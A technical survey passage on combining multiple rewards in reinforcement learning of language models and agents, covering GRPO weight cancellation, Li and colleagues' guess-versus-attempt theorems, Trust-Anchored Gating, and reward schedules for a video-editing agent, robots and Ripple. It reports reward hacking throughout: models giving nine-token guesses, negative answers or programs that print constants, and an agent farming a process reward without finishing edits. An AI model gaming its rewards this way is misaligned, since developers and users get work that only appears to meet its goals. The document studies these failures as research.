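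*GDPO* also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, using GRPO with equal weights on correctness and length. The length target was 4,000 tokens, and the trained model could write up to 32,000 during testing. Accuracy fell from 63.7% to 54.6% on AIME and from 94.6% to 93.9% on MATH, and it rose slightly on three other benchmarks. The loss on the hardest problems is real but far from a collapse. The missing format reward and the looser limits probably both helped prevent one. Yuan and colleagues' experiment isn't the only one to show a severe collapse, however. Li and colleagues saw Qwen and Llama models give short, wrong answers when rewarded for correctness and brevity.

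For some models, format and length rewards improve accuracy. With DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, which had no training in following instructions, equal fixed weights raised average accuracy from 8.5% to 15.9%, and AMRP raised it to 18.6%. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) rewarded only a proper mathematical format and a response about half as long as the maximum. The average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 36.6% to 56.8%, compared with 53.0% when they rewarded correct answers instead.

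Xin and colleagues explain that such models already know enough mathematics to solve many of the problems but often present their solutions badly. In their setup, a correct answer required proper formatting, so learning the format removed a common cause of failure. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had less to gain because the accuracy checker could evidently parse many of its badly formatted answers. When Xin and colleagues changed the length target to a tenth of the maximum, responses kept getting shorter, and accuracy rose early on but then fell.

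### Citations and correlated rewards

Yuan and colleagues repeated the comparison on questions that a model had to answer from three retrieved passages, with equal weights on correctness and citation quality. In one example, the answer in the passages was Rob Davies, but the model wrote a fluent description of the Department of Trade and Industry and cited the relevant document, which is easier than picking out the right name.

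On ELI5, a set of questions that call for long explanations, fixed weights lowered correctness and raised citation quality in both models tested. AMRP raised both scores:

| Model | Score on ELI5 | Untrained | Fixed weights | AMRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Correctness | 22.2 | 18.0 | 23.5 |
| | Citations | 39.0 | 44.6 | 59.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Correctness | 21.7 | 14.8 | 65.3 |
| | Citations | 38.9 | 71.7 | 77.0 |

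Unlike the mathematics result, this improvement doesn't depend on which criterion matters more. But the jump in Llama's correctness from 21.7 to 65.3 is somewhat suspicious. Chen and colleagues got correctness scores no higher than about 19 with earlier Llama models on the same kind of task. A language model assigns the score by judging whether an answer supports a list of reference claims, and that judgement also served as the training reward. Llama may have become much better at answering, or it may have learned a style that earns higher scores than its answers deserve. A human check of the answers would help settle this.

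Fixed weights worked well in the final test, which used general requests to a chatbot. A reward model called ArmoRM scored each response for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and the three scores tended to rise together. With equal fixed weights, all three of Qwen's scores improved, and their average rose from 57.9 to 78.9. AMRP raised it to 79.5. Llama averaged 81.0 with fixed weights and 81.6 with AMRP. These differences of about half a point come from single runs and are too small to show that adapting the weights helped. ArmoRM also supplied both the rewards and the final scores.

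## Correct answers against short answers: why a smaller weight may not help

When Yuan and colleagues gave accuracy twice the weight of each of the other rewards, they recovered less than half of the accuracy lost under equal weights. Li and colleagues used a higher ratio in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, the paper that defined hacking of a summed reward. They weighted correctness at 0.9 and a second reward at 0.1, but the model still sacrificed correctness in three of their four mathematics tests. One reason is that an easy reward can be worth pursuing even at a low weight. Another is that GRPO's normalisation can cancel the weight altogether.

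### A guess and a serious attempt

Li and colleagues explain the failure with a model simple enough to solve by hand. It has two pass-or-fail rewards, a primary one such as correctness and a secondary one such as brevity. For a given prompt, the policy can make a short guess, make a serious attempt, or do something that earns neither reward. The rewards for the guess and the attempt depend on two probabilities. The compatibility η is the chance that an answer meets both criteria. The primary success rate ρ is the chance that a serious attempt is correct when it doesn't meet both.

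| Outcome | Short guess | Serious attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | η | η |
| Correct only | 0 | (1 − η)ρ |
| Short only | 1 − η | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |

The total reward is f(1, 0) for an answer that is correct but not short, f(0, 1) for one that is short but wrong, and so on. Li and colleagues call a rule for combining the two scores symmetric if swapping them never changes the total, so that f(1, 0) = f(0, 1). An equally weighted sum is symmetric.

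Their Theorem 1 concerns symmetric rules under which a higher score never lowers the total and one success pays more than none. If η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO drives the probability of the short guess to 1, whatever the policy did at the start. (The theorem follows the average update and ignores sampling noise.)

The proof starts from what the two actions earn. Both have the same chance η of meeting both criteria, so that part cancels. In the remaining cases the guess always collects f(0, 1), while the attempt collects the same amount only with probability ρ. On average the guess therefore earns more by

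(1 − η)(1 − ρ)(f(1, 0) − f(0, 0))

An answer's GRPO advantage never falls when its own reward rises and the rest of the group stays fixed. The guess therefore has a higher average advantage than the attempt. This doesn't show that the guess takes over, because training also changes an action's probability in proportion to how often the policy samples it. If the attempt is common and the guess is rare, the attempt's lead over the guess can grow for a while as both replace useless answers. Once the useless answers are gone, the advantages of the two remaining actions must average zero, so the guess has a positive advantage and the attempt a negative one.

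With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, an equally weighted sum gives the guess an average reward of 1.1 and the attempt 1.01. If the designers' true reward is 0.9 for correctness plus 0.1 for brevity, the guess is worth 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19 and the attempt is worth 0.9 × 0.91 + 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.83. Li and colleagues started the calculation from a policy that made a serious attempt 45% of the time and guessed 5% of the time. Serious attempts became more common at first and then disappeared, so training ended at a true reward of 0.19 when 0.83 was available.

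The theorem describes where training eventually ends up, but getting there can take a very long time. In this example the guess needed 10,235 updates to reach a probability of 0.99, and in a less favourable one it needed about a million. The model also keeps η and ρ fixed, whereas training is meant to raise them. A language model can learn to write answers that are both correct and short, and an ordinary sum gives those the highest reward. Jiang and colleagues raised accuracy with a sum of accuracy and length rewards. The theorem is best read as an explanation of how a sum can turn a policy away from mostly correct behaviour, not as a prediction that it will.

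### How small the weight must be

Theorem 1 doesn't cover unequal weights, because they make f(1, 0) differ from f(0, 1). Let w_P be the weight on correctness and w_A the weight on brevity, and suppose that no answer can be both correct and short, so η = 0. The attempt earns ρw_P on average and the guess earns w_A. A method that simply follows expected reward settles on the attempt only if

w_A < ρw_P

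With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, a short wrong answer gets a higher expected reward on any prompt where ρ, the rate at which the model solves it, is below one ninth, or about 0.11. A smaller w_A lowers this threshold but doesn't remove it. Similarly, any fixed weight on consistency left some editing requests for which copying the photograph got a higher reward.

GRPO makes hard prompts worse. Suppose that one of eight answers is short and none is correct. The rewards are w_A and seven zeros, with a mean of w_A/8 and a standard deviation of √7 · w_A/8. The short answer's advantage is

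(w_A − w_A/8) / (√7 · w_A/8) = √7 ≈ 2.65

If K of n answers are short and none is correct, each short answer gets an advantage of √((n − K)/K). The weight cancels, so weights of 0.1 and 0.001 give the same update. Wang found the same cancellation when a small prediction reward dominated the training of household agents. The weight can also cancel among successful answers. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) rewards answers for agreeing with the majority, and when all the answers agree, a small extra reward produces full-sized advantages.

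A single success in a group receives all of the positive advantage, while the negative advantage is divided among the failures. Suppose a group contains one short guess and seven serious attempts, each attempt has a 20% chance of being correct, and brevity has a tiny weight. In 21% of such groups no attempt succeeds, so the guess has the highest reward and gets an advantage of +2.65. In the other 79% the guess is one of several failures and gets about −0.53 on average. Its overall average is +0.13, so training makes guessing more likely however small the weight is. If the attempts succeed 30% of the time, the average is −0.37 and a small enough weight is safe.

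Li and colleagues calculated the largest ratio w_A/w_P at which training still settles on the serious attempt, using groups of eight with η = 0. The table gives this ratio for two starting policies, one that made serious attempts 85% of the time and one that guessed 60% of the time.

| ρ | Following expected reward | GRPO, mostly attempts at first | GRPO, mostly guesses at first |
|---|---|---|---|
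| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | None |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | None | None |

"None" means that guessing won at every ratio tested, down to 0.001. On easy prompts, GRPO is safe at higher ratios than expected reward is, because a short wrong answer among correct ones gets a large negative advantage. On hard prompts, the safe range disappears. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1, a ratio of 0.11, are safe at ρ = 0.3 from one starting policy and unsafe from the other. These thresholds come from numerical calculation rather than a theorem, but they explain why one weight can't suit a training set that mixes easy and hard problems.

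They also suggest repairs that keep the sum. Omitting the division by the standard deviation restores the milder condition w_A < ρw_P. Li and colleagues tested that change only with equal weights, where Theorem 1 still applies, so their experiments don't show whether a small weight would work without the division. Another option is to discard groups in which every attempt fails. Wang tried this with the household agents. It prevented the collapse, but the success rate reached only 39.6%, compared with 49.5% for training without the prediction reward.

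### Short guesses, negative answers and programs that do nothing

In the mathematics experiments, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on hard problems for 500 steps, with at most 512 tokens per answer. The secondary reward went to answers under 200 tokens in one setting and to any negative final answer in the other. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) had planted this second flaw in a grader to study hacking. Only about 5% of the problems have a negative solution.

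The table gives pass@4, the chance that at least one of four answers to a problem is correct.

| Training reward | 1.7B, brief | 1.7B, negative | 4B, brief | 4B, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.634 |
| Equal sum | 0.138 | 0.026 | 0.220 | 0.041 |
| 0.9 correctness + 0.1 secondary | 0.202 | 0.040 | 0.213 | 0.616 |
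| Minimum of the two | 0.142 | 0.387 | 0.219 | 0.051 |
| Lagrangian | 0.140 | 0.035 | 0.222 | 0.040 |
| Trust-Anchored Gating | 0.453 | 0.494 | 0.581 | 0.632 |

When the rewards for correctness and brevity were added with equal weights, both models ended up writing only a guessed number in an answer box, and their responses averaged nine tokens. With a reward for negative answers instead of brevity, more than 99% of their answers were negative. MO-GRPO, which normalises each reward separately, collapsed in the same way in all four settings.

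Whether the brevity results count as reward hacking depends on the baseline. Training on the equal sum raised the 4B model's accuracy on single answers from 4.9% to 20.7%. The untrained model averaged 497 tokens per answer and presumably ran out of room on most problems, so even guessing was an improvement. *Correlated Proxies* would compare this run with the starting model, and by that standard it isn't reward hacking. Li and colleagues compare it with training on correctness alone, which reached 50.3%. The negative-answer runs did end below the starting model, but nobody wants negative answers for their own sake, so those runs are closer to the familiar problem of a faulty reward.

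Programming gives a cleaner example. Correctness meant passing every test, and the secondary reward went to programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds. Speed is a reasonable goal, and some correct programs were that fast. But training on the equally weighted sum lowered the smaller model's pass@4 from 0.176 to 0.096 and the larger model's from 0.459 to 0.350, while training on correctness alone raised them to 0.325 and 0.593. When Li and colleagues tightened the limit to 3 milliseconds, which no correct program in the test set met, pass@4 fell to 0.000 and 0.108. In their examples from both settings, the 1.7B model's program prints a constant without reading its input.

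Some models found the compatible solution. Li and colleagues also trained two Llama models with a brevity limit of 128 tokens. With the equal sum, the eight-billion-parameter model learned to reason within the limit and kept its accuracy between 55% and 62%, well below the 76.6% it reached with correctness alone. With the same sum, the three-billion-parameter model ended up guessing without reasoning.

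### Lowering the weight in practice

On the 1.7B model, Li and colleagues varied the weight on negative answers from 0.5 down to 0.1. Smaller weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended with nearly all answers negative and accuracy of 2% to 3%, compared with 31% when the reward was for correctness alone.

The 4B model was the exception. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it reached a pass@4 of 0.616, close to the 0.634 for correctness alone, and only 4.1% of its answers were negative. The thresholds probably explain this, since a model that solves more problems has fewer groups without a correct answer. But it would be unwise to rely on this result, because the same model collapsed at the same weights when the secondary reward was brevity, and a run that looks stable may not have collapsed yet. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with equal weights kept pace with correctness-only training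 for most of its run, then fell to 4.4% accuracy.

The 4B model's brevity run also helps to separate the two explanations for the failure. At the end, all of its answers were short and 20.0% were correct, which gives a weighted reward of 0.9 × 0.200 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28. The model trained on correctness alone got 50.3% right and kept 19.9% short, which scores 0.47 by the same formula. The 0.9 and 0.1 weights therefore favoured the better model, but training on them with GRPO still ended at the worse one, as the cancelled weight would lead us to expect. With equal weights, the collapsed model scores higher, 1.21 to 0.70, so in that case the reward itself favoured the wrong behaviour.

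*GDPO* tested a milder case by lowering the weight on a 4,000-token length limit while training DeepSeek-R1-7B on mathematics. Cutting the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference to how often answers on AIME exceeded the limit. The model clearly began to write longer answers only when the weight was cut to 0.25.

### Why the minimum and the Lagrangian rule failed

The minimum of the two scores is 1 for an answer that is both correct and short, and 0 for any other answer. Theorem 1 doesn't apply because a short wrong answer scores 0, but a long correct answer also scores 0. Fewer than 1% of the untrained models' answers were both correct and short, and the easiest way to produce more of them was to guess, since a nine-token guess is sometimes right.

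With negative answers, the minimum can be above 0 only on the 5% of problems whose solution is negative. The 1.7B model had little to learn from and stalled at 0.387. The 4B model gave negative answers 76% of the time, which lost it no reward on the other 95% of problems because every answer there earned 0.

The Lagrangian rule adjusts its weight during training to satisfy a constraint, in this case that at least half of the answers earn the secondary reward. The training reward is R_P + νR_A, where R_P and R_A are the two scores. The weight ν starts at 0.5, and after each batch

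new ν = max(0, ν + 0.05 × (0.5 − share of answers that earn R_A))

Once every answer is short, ν falls by 0.025 per batch and reaches zero in about twenty steps. From then on the model trains on correctness alone, yet in all four settings it finished about as badly as it did with the equal sum.

This is close to the test of lock-in that Yuan and colleagues' experiments lacked. The incentive to guess was gone, but a model that writes nine tokens never produces a page of reasoning for training to reinforce. Wang found the same persistence in the household agents, where neither fading out the prediction reward nor removing the division by the standard deviation restored a collapsed policy. The Lagrangian rule handled brevity better on the Llama models, and accuracy stayed above 60%. Li and colleagues don't report a version that constrains correctness, which would be the more natural way to protect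 it.

A penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't help either. A weak penalty didn't prevent the collapse on the Qwen models, and one a hundred times stronger stopped nearly all learning.

### Trust-Anchored Gating

Li and colleagues' own remedy, Trust-Anchored Gating or TAG, pays the secondary reward only when the primary one is met. With one primary reward and several secondary rewards R_k, the total is

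R = R_P × (1 + Σλ_kR_k) / (1 + Σλ_k)

where each λ_k sets the size of a bonus. Their main experiments have one secondary reward and λ = 1, so a wrong answer earns 0, a long correct answer ½ and a short correct answer 1. The formula that stopped the image editor from copying its input is the same rule with λ = ⅔.

Theorem 2 is the counterpart of Theorem 1 for a gate on the primary reward. If η < 1 and ρ > 0, GRPO settles on the serious attempt from any starting policy and for any positive λ. The proof is the same as before with the actions swapped. Joint success cancels again, but the guess now earns nothing in the remaining cases, so the attempt is ahead by (1 − η)ρ/(1 + λ). With η = 0.1, ρ = 0.9 and λ = 1, the attempt earns 0.505 and the guess 0.1. The gate also removes the problem of the cancelled weight, because in a group without a correct answer every response scores 0 and there is no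 update.

TAG stayed within about 0.05 of the pass@4 for correctness alone while shortening answers by 33% on the 1.7B model and 44% on the 4B model. It matched correctness-only training in the negative-answer and programming tests, and its programs ran 11% to 14% faster when the secondary reward was for speed. With correctness, brevity and negative answers combined, TAG kept 82% and 90% of the accuracy from correctness alone, while the equal sum fell below 2% accuracy.

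Other work supports the gate, which gives the length reward only to correct answers. In *GDPO*, it raised DeepSeek-R1-7B's AIME accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% with GDPO. However, more answers broke the length limit, 29.2% instead of 2.1% with GRPO and 12.3% instead of 0.2% with GDPO. Changing the length reward's weight had a steady effect with the gate, but not without it. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) describes a similar comparison on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, in which the gate improved both accuracy and length.

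### Choosing the primary reward by measurement

TAG needs to know which reward is primary. Li and colleagues choose it by training a separate copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps and measuring how far each copy has drifted. The measure is the reverse KL divergence per token. They sample answers from the trained copy and average

log(probability under the trained copy / probability under the original model)

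over the tokens. The result is large if training has produced behaviour that the original model would almost never show, such as a bare guess to every question. The reward with the smallest drift becomes the anchor, the one that controls the gate.

Correctness was selected over the secondary reward in every test. On the 1.7B model, the drift was 0.29 for correctness and 3.47 for brevity, and across all settings the secondary reward caused 2.8 to 23 times as much drift as correctness. Drift was measured on samples from the trained model because samples from the original model would miss the new behaviour. On the 4B model, using the original model's samples would have led to brevity being selected over correctness.

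The procedure finds the reward that changes the model least, which may not be the most important one. If the original model always followed a trivial format rule, every answer would earn the same reward, so training on that rule would change nothing and the procedure would choose it as the anchor. Li and colleagues acknowledge that low drift doesn't guarantee agreement with the true reward. In most projects, developers already know that correctness comes first, so they can use the gate without the extra training runs.

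### Where the gate still fails

Theorem 2 assumes that a serious attempt is as likely as a guess to be both correct and short. On a hard problem, though, every serious attempt may be long. If a long attempt is correct with probability s and a short guess with probability g, then under TAG the attempt earns s/(1 + λ) on average and the guess earns g. With λ = 1, a guess that is right 12% of the time, about the collapsed 1.7B model's accuracy, earns 0.12, while a long solution that is right 20% of the time earns only 0.10. The minimum rule is equivalent to an infinite λ, so under it any chance of a lucky guess beats a long solution.

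This may explain why the 1.7B model did worse after TAG training with brevity than after training on correctness alone. The share of its answers that were short and wrong was 38.6%, compared with about 7%, and its accuracy was 28.2%, compared with 31.0%. When λ varied from 0.25 to 4, accuracy stayed between 25.4% and 28.2%, and the share of short wrong answers was highest, at about 45%, for the two largest values of λ.

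The gate can also penalize correct answers on easy problems. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 model, derives this for a reward with the same three levels. If a share p of a group is correct and half of the correct answers are short, the mean reward is 0.75p. A long correct answer earns 0.5, so its advantage is negative when p exceeds two thirds. Training then makes long correct solutions less likely, even if their reasoning is sound. The report proposes replacing any negative advantage of a correct answer with zero.

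In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that gating doesn't always prevent a collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B for 1,200 steps with a brevity bonus for correct answers only. One run kept 84.4% accuracy on MATH-500 with 59% fewer tokens, while another with a different random seed fell to 59.6%. Three runs that also applied a length term to wrong answers all collapsed, even when its weight was 0.01. Lee and colleagues blame the length term, but one of the two runs without it also collapsed, so three collapses in three runs are modest evidence. The sign of the term in their formula is also the opposite of what their explanation describes, which makes it hard to tell what the model was rewarded for. They argue that pass-or-fail length rewards don't cause this kind of collapse, but Li and colleagues' brevity reward was pass-or-fail, and the equal sum still collapsed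 with it.

As in image editing, a gate provides little training signal when almost every attempt fails. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an agent that stopped hacking its behavioural rewards once they depended on correctness, and attributes part of the success to a correctness score that gave partial credit. For harder tasks, it recommends training on example solutions first or starting with easier problems. Gates are also harder to set up when scores aren't pass-or-fail, because someone has to choose a threshold. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), gates with several different thresholds lowered task rewards and made responses too short, while multiplying the task reward by a length factor shortened responses without lowering the task reward.

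Li and colleagues' theorems cover only the case of two pass-or-fail rewards, and their experiments used only artificial secondary rewards. TAG also needs one reward that takes priority over the others. A chatbot that has to be both helpful and harmless may not have one, and Li and colleagues leave that case to future work.

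## A video-editing agent: removing a helper reward during training

A gated reward gives a model little to learn from while nearly every attempt fails, which is when extra guidance would help most. One alternative is to add an ungated helper reward and remove it partway through training. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, tried this with an agent that edits film trailers. With the helper at a fixed weight, the agent kept examining footage, and 44.1% of its runs hit a limit before it had finished. When they phased the helper out, that share fell to 6.2%, and the agent's average score was higher than with no helper.

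### The agent and its two rewards

The agent is Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model that reads text and images. It has at most 100 turns, and in each one it can call tools that show it video frames, transcribe or measure sound, or run editing commands.

Zhao and colleagues built 797 tasks from 49 films and their released trailers, and kept 81 tasks from six of the films for testing. The tasks follow four stages of editing:

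- Content Selection: choose which of 21 to 36 shots belong in a stretch of the trailer.
- Narrative Sequencing: put shuffled shots in order.
- Rough Cut: choose where each shot starts and ends.
- Fine Cut: add dialogue, music and transitions to a fixed sequence of pictures, and produce the finished video.

The outcome reward scores the finished edit from 0 to 1. For the first two types, a program compares the edit with the real trailer. For Rough Cut, the score combines a timing check with grades from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and for Fine Cut it uses only Gemini's grades. A missing or invalid edit scores 0.

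For the process reward, a different model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, reads the record of a run and gives each turn +1 for useful new information, a verified correction or real progress on the edit, 0 for routine work, and −1 for errors or needless repetition. It judges each turn three times, and the average is the turn's score.

Training used GRPO with eight attempts at each task. The advantage of turn t is

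Aₜ = A(outcome) + λ · Aₜ(process)

The outcome term compares the whole run with the other attempts, so it is the same for every turn in the run. The process term compares each turn's score with the scores for the same turn number in the other attempts. As in GDPO, the weight λ comes after normalisation, so it doesn't cancel. The fixed weight was 0.5.

### Gathering evidence without delivering

After about update 30 of 50, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. Over the last ten updates, the outcome reward on training tasks averaged 0.257, compared with 0.356 for an agent trained on the outcome alone. These are the results on the test tasks:

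| | Untrained | Outcome only | Fixed λ | Decaying λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, first three task types | 0.388 | 0.559 | 0.41 | 0.568 |
| Fine Cut score | 0.152 | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
| Average score, all tasks | 0.284 | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |
| Runs cut off at a limit | 1.5% | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |
| Turns per run | 41.7 | 45.1 | 82.4 | 56.9 |
| Tool calls per run | 61.4 | 52.2 | 165.8 | 99.5 |
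| Images viewed per run | 32.2 | 84.2 | 143.6 | 129.8 |

The agent trained with the fixed weight averaged 70 to 85 turns on the first three task types, compared with 32 to 38 for the outcome-only agent. On Content Selection, the score fell from the untrained agent's 0.657 to 0.482, about what an agent would get by selecting every shot. On Fine Cut, however, the process reward improved the edits. The untrained agent already used 87 turns there, so its runs could hardly get longer.

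The judge's rules may explain why the agent put off finishing. The agent can earn a point for looking at new footage but earns nothing just for writing a valid file. The penalty for repetition applies only when the agent runs an identical command three turns in a row with matching results, so the agent can avoid it by varying the command slightly.

In an invented example, all eight attempts reach turn 30. Six inspect something useful and score 1, while two submit their edits and score 0. Submitting then gets a process advantage of −1.62. After multiplying by λ, the advantage is −0.81 for submitting and +0.27 for inspecting. The outcome term can outweigh this, but it raises or lowers every turn in a run together, so it can't single out the decision to submit.

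As before, whether the fixed-weight run counts as reward hacking depends on the baseline. Its average score is above the untrained agent's but well below the outcome-only agent's. Zhao and colleagues call it reward hacking because the process reward rose to the detriment of the edits.

### What lasted after the process reward ended

In the other version, λ stays at 0.5 through update 20 and then follows

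λ = 0.5 × (1 − (u − 20)/10)³

where u is the update number. It reaches zero at update 30 and stays there. The cube makes most of the fall happen early, so λ is 0.36 at update 21 and only 0.06 at update 25.

On the first three task types, the resulting agent did about as well as the outcome-only agent, averaging 0.568 against 0.559. On Fine Cut, it scored 0.141 higher than the untrained model, while the outcome-only agent scored 0.050 higher.

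Fine Cut may benefit most because its runs mix good and bad steps. The process judge rated 17% of the untrained agent's Fine Cut turns as positive and 36% as negative. On the other types, it rated 43% to 55% as positive and 9% to 12% as negative. An outcome reward reinforces all the decisions in a successful run, including the mistakes, whereas a process reward can score good and bad steps differently. The judge's ratings aren't independent evidence, though, because the same judge supplied the training reward.

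The agent kept much of the behaviour that the process reward had encouraged. It still viewed about 130 images per run, compared with 84 after outcome-only training. Its reasoning was longer than with the fixed weight, and phrases that suggest self-correction, such as "let me re-check", appeared in 36% of turns instead of 25%. The phrase count doesn't show whether the corrections worked. Tool calls fell by 40%, so the agent did less redundant work while still looking at the footage.

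The benefits of a helper reward can last after it is removed, because removing it doesn't undo what the model has learned. From then on, training mainly changes behaviour that the remaining reward favours or penalises. Outcome-only training also made the agent view more images, which suggests that looking at footage improves edits. The outcome reward can therefore keep the agent looking at footage while discouraging runs that never finish.

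A helper can also produce better attempts for the main reward to reinforce. In *Guide, Then Let Go*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this with a temporary teacher instead of a helper reward. They trained language models on simulated household, shopping and science tasks. An extra training term moved the student's word choices towards those of the teacher, a smaller model already trained on the task. Early in training, this reduced the number of groups in which every attempt failed, and the student kept improving after they removed the teacher. When they kept the teacher term at a constant weight, the student levelled off near the teacher's success rate.

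Bad behaviors can persist in the same way, as they did in Wang's household agents and the models trained with the Lagrangian rule. At update 20, the video agent's outcome reward had not yet started to fall, so training still had good edits to reinforce.

### Dates chosen after the failure

Zhao and colleagues chose updates 20 to 30 for the decay after seeing the fixed-weight run go wrong, and a new project wouldn't have that hindsight. They started the decaying run from a copy of the fixed-weight agent at update 20, so the two runs share their first 20 updates and the comparison is fairly clean. They report no other decay dates and only one training run for each version. The gap of 0.009 on the first three task types could easily be chance. The Fine Cut gain is more convincing, although it rests on 26 test tasks and a model's grades.

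The decaying λ averages about 0.22 over the 50 updates. Without a comparison run at a constant 0.22, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the timing and how much from using less process reward overall. In Li and colleagues' mathematics experiments, smaller constant weights often only delayed the collapse, which is some reason to think the timing mattered.

A gate that gives the helper reward only when the final result is good enough would avoid the need to schedule the reward's removal. *OpenReward* (2025) describes a model that uses tools to judge long answers and is rewarded for tool use only if its verdict is correct. The model searched too much without this gate and too little when trained on the outcome reward alone. For video editing, a gate would need a threshold for how good the finished edit must be.

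Another safeguard is to reward progress in a form that cancels out over a run. Designers give each state s a value Φ(s) for how promising it is, and pay the agent for the change in Φ. An agent that makes progress and then loses it gains nothing overall. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a changing weight breaks this unless each value carries its own weight. Leaving out discounting of future rewards, the payment for moving from s to s′ should be

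wₖ₊₁Φ(s′) − wₖΦ(s)

and not wₖ(Φ(s′) − Φ(s)). With the second form, an agent could gain by making progress while the weight is high and losing it while the weight is low. The video judge's scores have neither form, so nothing makes the reward for extra inspection cancel out.

### Which reward comes first

Some schedules introduce a reward gradually instead of removing one. In an early example, *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated two-legged robot to cross an obstacle course. The robot received a reward for moving forward and a penalty for falling. An untrained robot falls far more often than it walks, so it can learn to stand still to avoid the penalty.

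MacGlashan and colleagues diagnosed the problem by predicting the future total of each reward component separately and measuring how much each one affected the robot's choice of action. The failure penalty had the most influence early in training, and forward progress had the most later. They therefore started the penalty's weight at 0.01 and raised it to about 1 over a million training steps. Across ten trials, this increased forward progress during the first 200,000 steps. The same algorithm eventually learned a good policy without the schedule, so the benefit was faster learning.

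In *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026) tested the idea on a wider range of simulated robots. They trained on the task reward alone and later phased in rewards for qualities such as smooth movement. On four object-handling tasks, with a final weight of 0.25 for these extra rewards, the success rate was 97.6%, compared with 62.1% when all the rewards applied from the start. With a final weight of 0.75, success was close to zero whether or not the extra rewards were phased in. Phasing in rewards can help training reach a good policy, but it can't compensate for final weights under which a bad policy scores higher.

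Ding, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Ripple*, used two phases to train a system that generates video and sound together in real time, mostly of people talking. The weights changed after 200 steps:

| Reward | Steps 1–200 | Steps 201–400 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound matches picture | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Speech matches script | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Picture quality | 0 | 0.6 |
| Sound quality | 0 | 0.2 |

They compared this plan with using all four rewards from the start, and tested the results on 50 prompts for 30-second videos:

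| Training | Picture and sound quality | Speech accuracy | Synchronisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.738 | 0.386 | 0.553 |
| All four rewards from the start | 0.723 | 0.382 | 0.546 |
| Two phases | 0.751 | 0.405 | 0.579 |

The fixed sum did slightly worse than no reinforcement learning on every measure. Ding and colleagues suspect conflicting gradients, but they don't report measuring gradient conflict, and conflict alone would normally still let at least one reward improve. The test videos were more than four times as long as the training clips, so part of the problem may be that the training didn't carry over to longer videos. The effect of timing is also uncertain, because Ding and colleagues don't report a fixed sum that uses the plan's average weights over both phases, which were 0.3 for each of the two matching rewards.

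The first phase of each schedule is meant to produce attempts that the later rewards can improve, though the schedules start with different kinds of reward. The robots start with the task reward because they can satisfy the penalty by doing nothing. Ripple starts with the reward for matching sound to picture because a polished video is of little use if the speech is wrong. The video editor starts with a helper reward for individual steps because the final score gives poor guidance over a long run.

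Whether a reward should remain at the end of training depends on what the other rewards measure. The process reward can be removed because the outcome reward already measures the finished edit. Synchronisation is a goal in its own right that the two quality scores don't measure, so Ripple keeps a small weight on it.

The evidence on how suddenly to change the weights is mixed. Ripple switched at once. Freitag and colleagues found little difference between instant and gradual changes, though longer ones did slightly better. In *ToolRL* (2025), which trained language models to use tools, changing the scale of the rewards abruptly lowered performance, while changing it gradually improved performance.

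### What a preset plan cannot know

A preset schedule depends only on how much training has passed, so it can't adjust if a model learns more slowly than expected or has already started to exploit a reward. This matters less when a wide range of switching times works well. Freitag and colleagues got similar results whether they switched after 500,000 or a million steps. Switching after 250,000 was worse, probably because the robots hadn't yet learned the task, but it was still better than using the full reward from the start.

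Huang and colleagues found more sensitivity when they reduced their teacher's weight to zero in a straight line over different numbers of updates. The table gives success rates for each kind of task:

| Updates until the teacher's weight reaches zero | Household | Shopping | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 83.9% | 74.0% | 47.1% |
| 40 | 74.0% | 75.0% | 29.7% |
| 60 | 76.3% | 68.5% | 45.1% |
| 80 | 77.9% | 68.8% | 44.0% |

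The best length was 20 updates for household and science tasks and 40 for shopping. The figures are probably noisy, since there is no obvious reason for 40 updates to be so much worse on science tasks than 20 or 60. A rule that set the weight from the measured gap between student and teacher did slightly better than the best preset length on all three kinds of task, without a search over lengths.

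The video agent's schedule used the same timing for all four task types, even though the fixed process reward improved Fine Cut and harmed the others. Its designers could choose that timing only after watching one run fail. The lengthening runs might have given an earlier warning, but a preset schedule cannot respond to it.

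## Images of a given subject: changing the weights within one generation

The schedules for the video editor, the robots and Ripple changed the reward weights as training went on. Image generators make each picture in many steps, so the weights can instead change from step to step. This schedule restarts with every picture, so nobody has to guess when in training a model will begin to exploit a reward.

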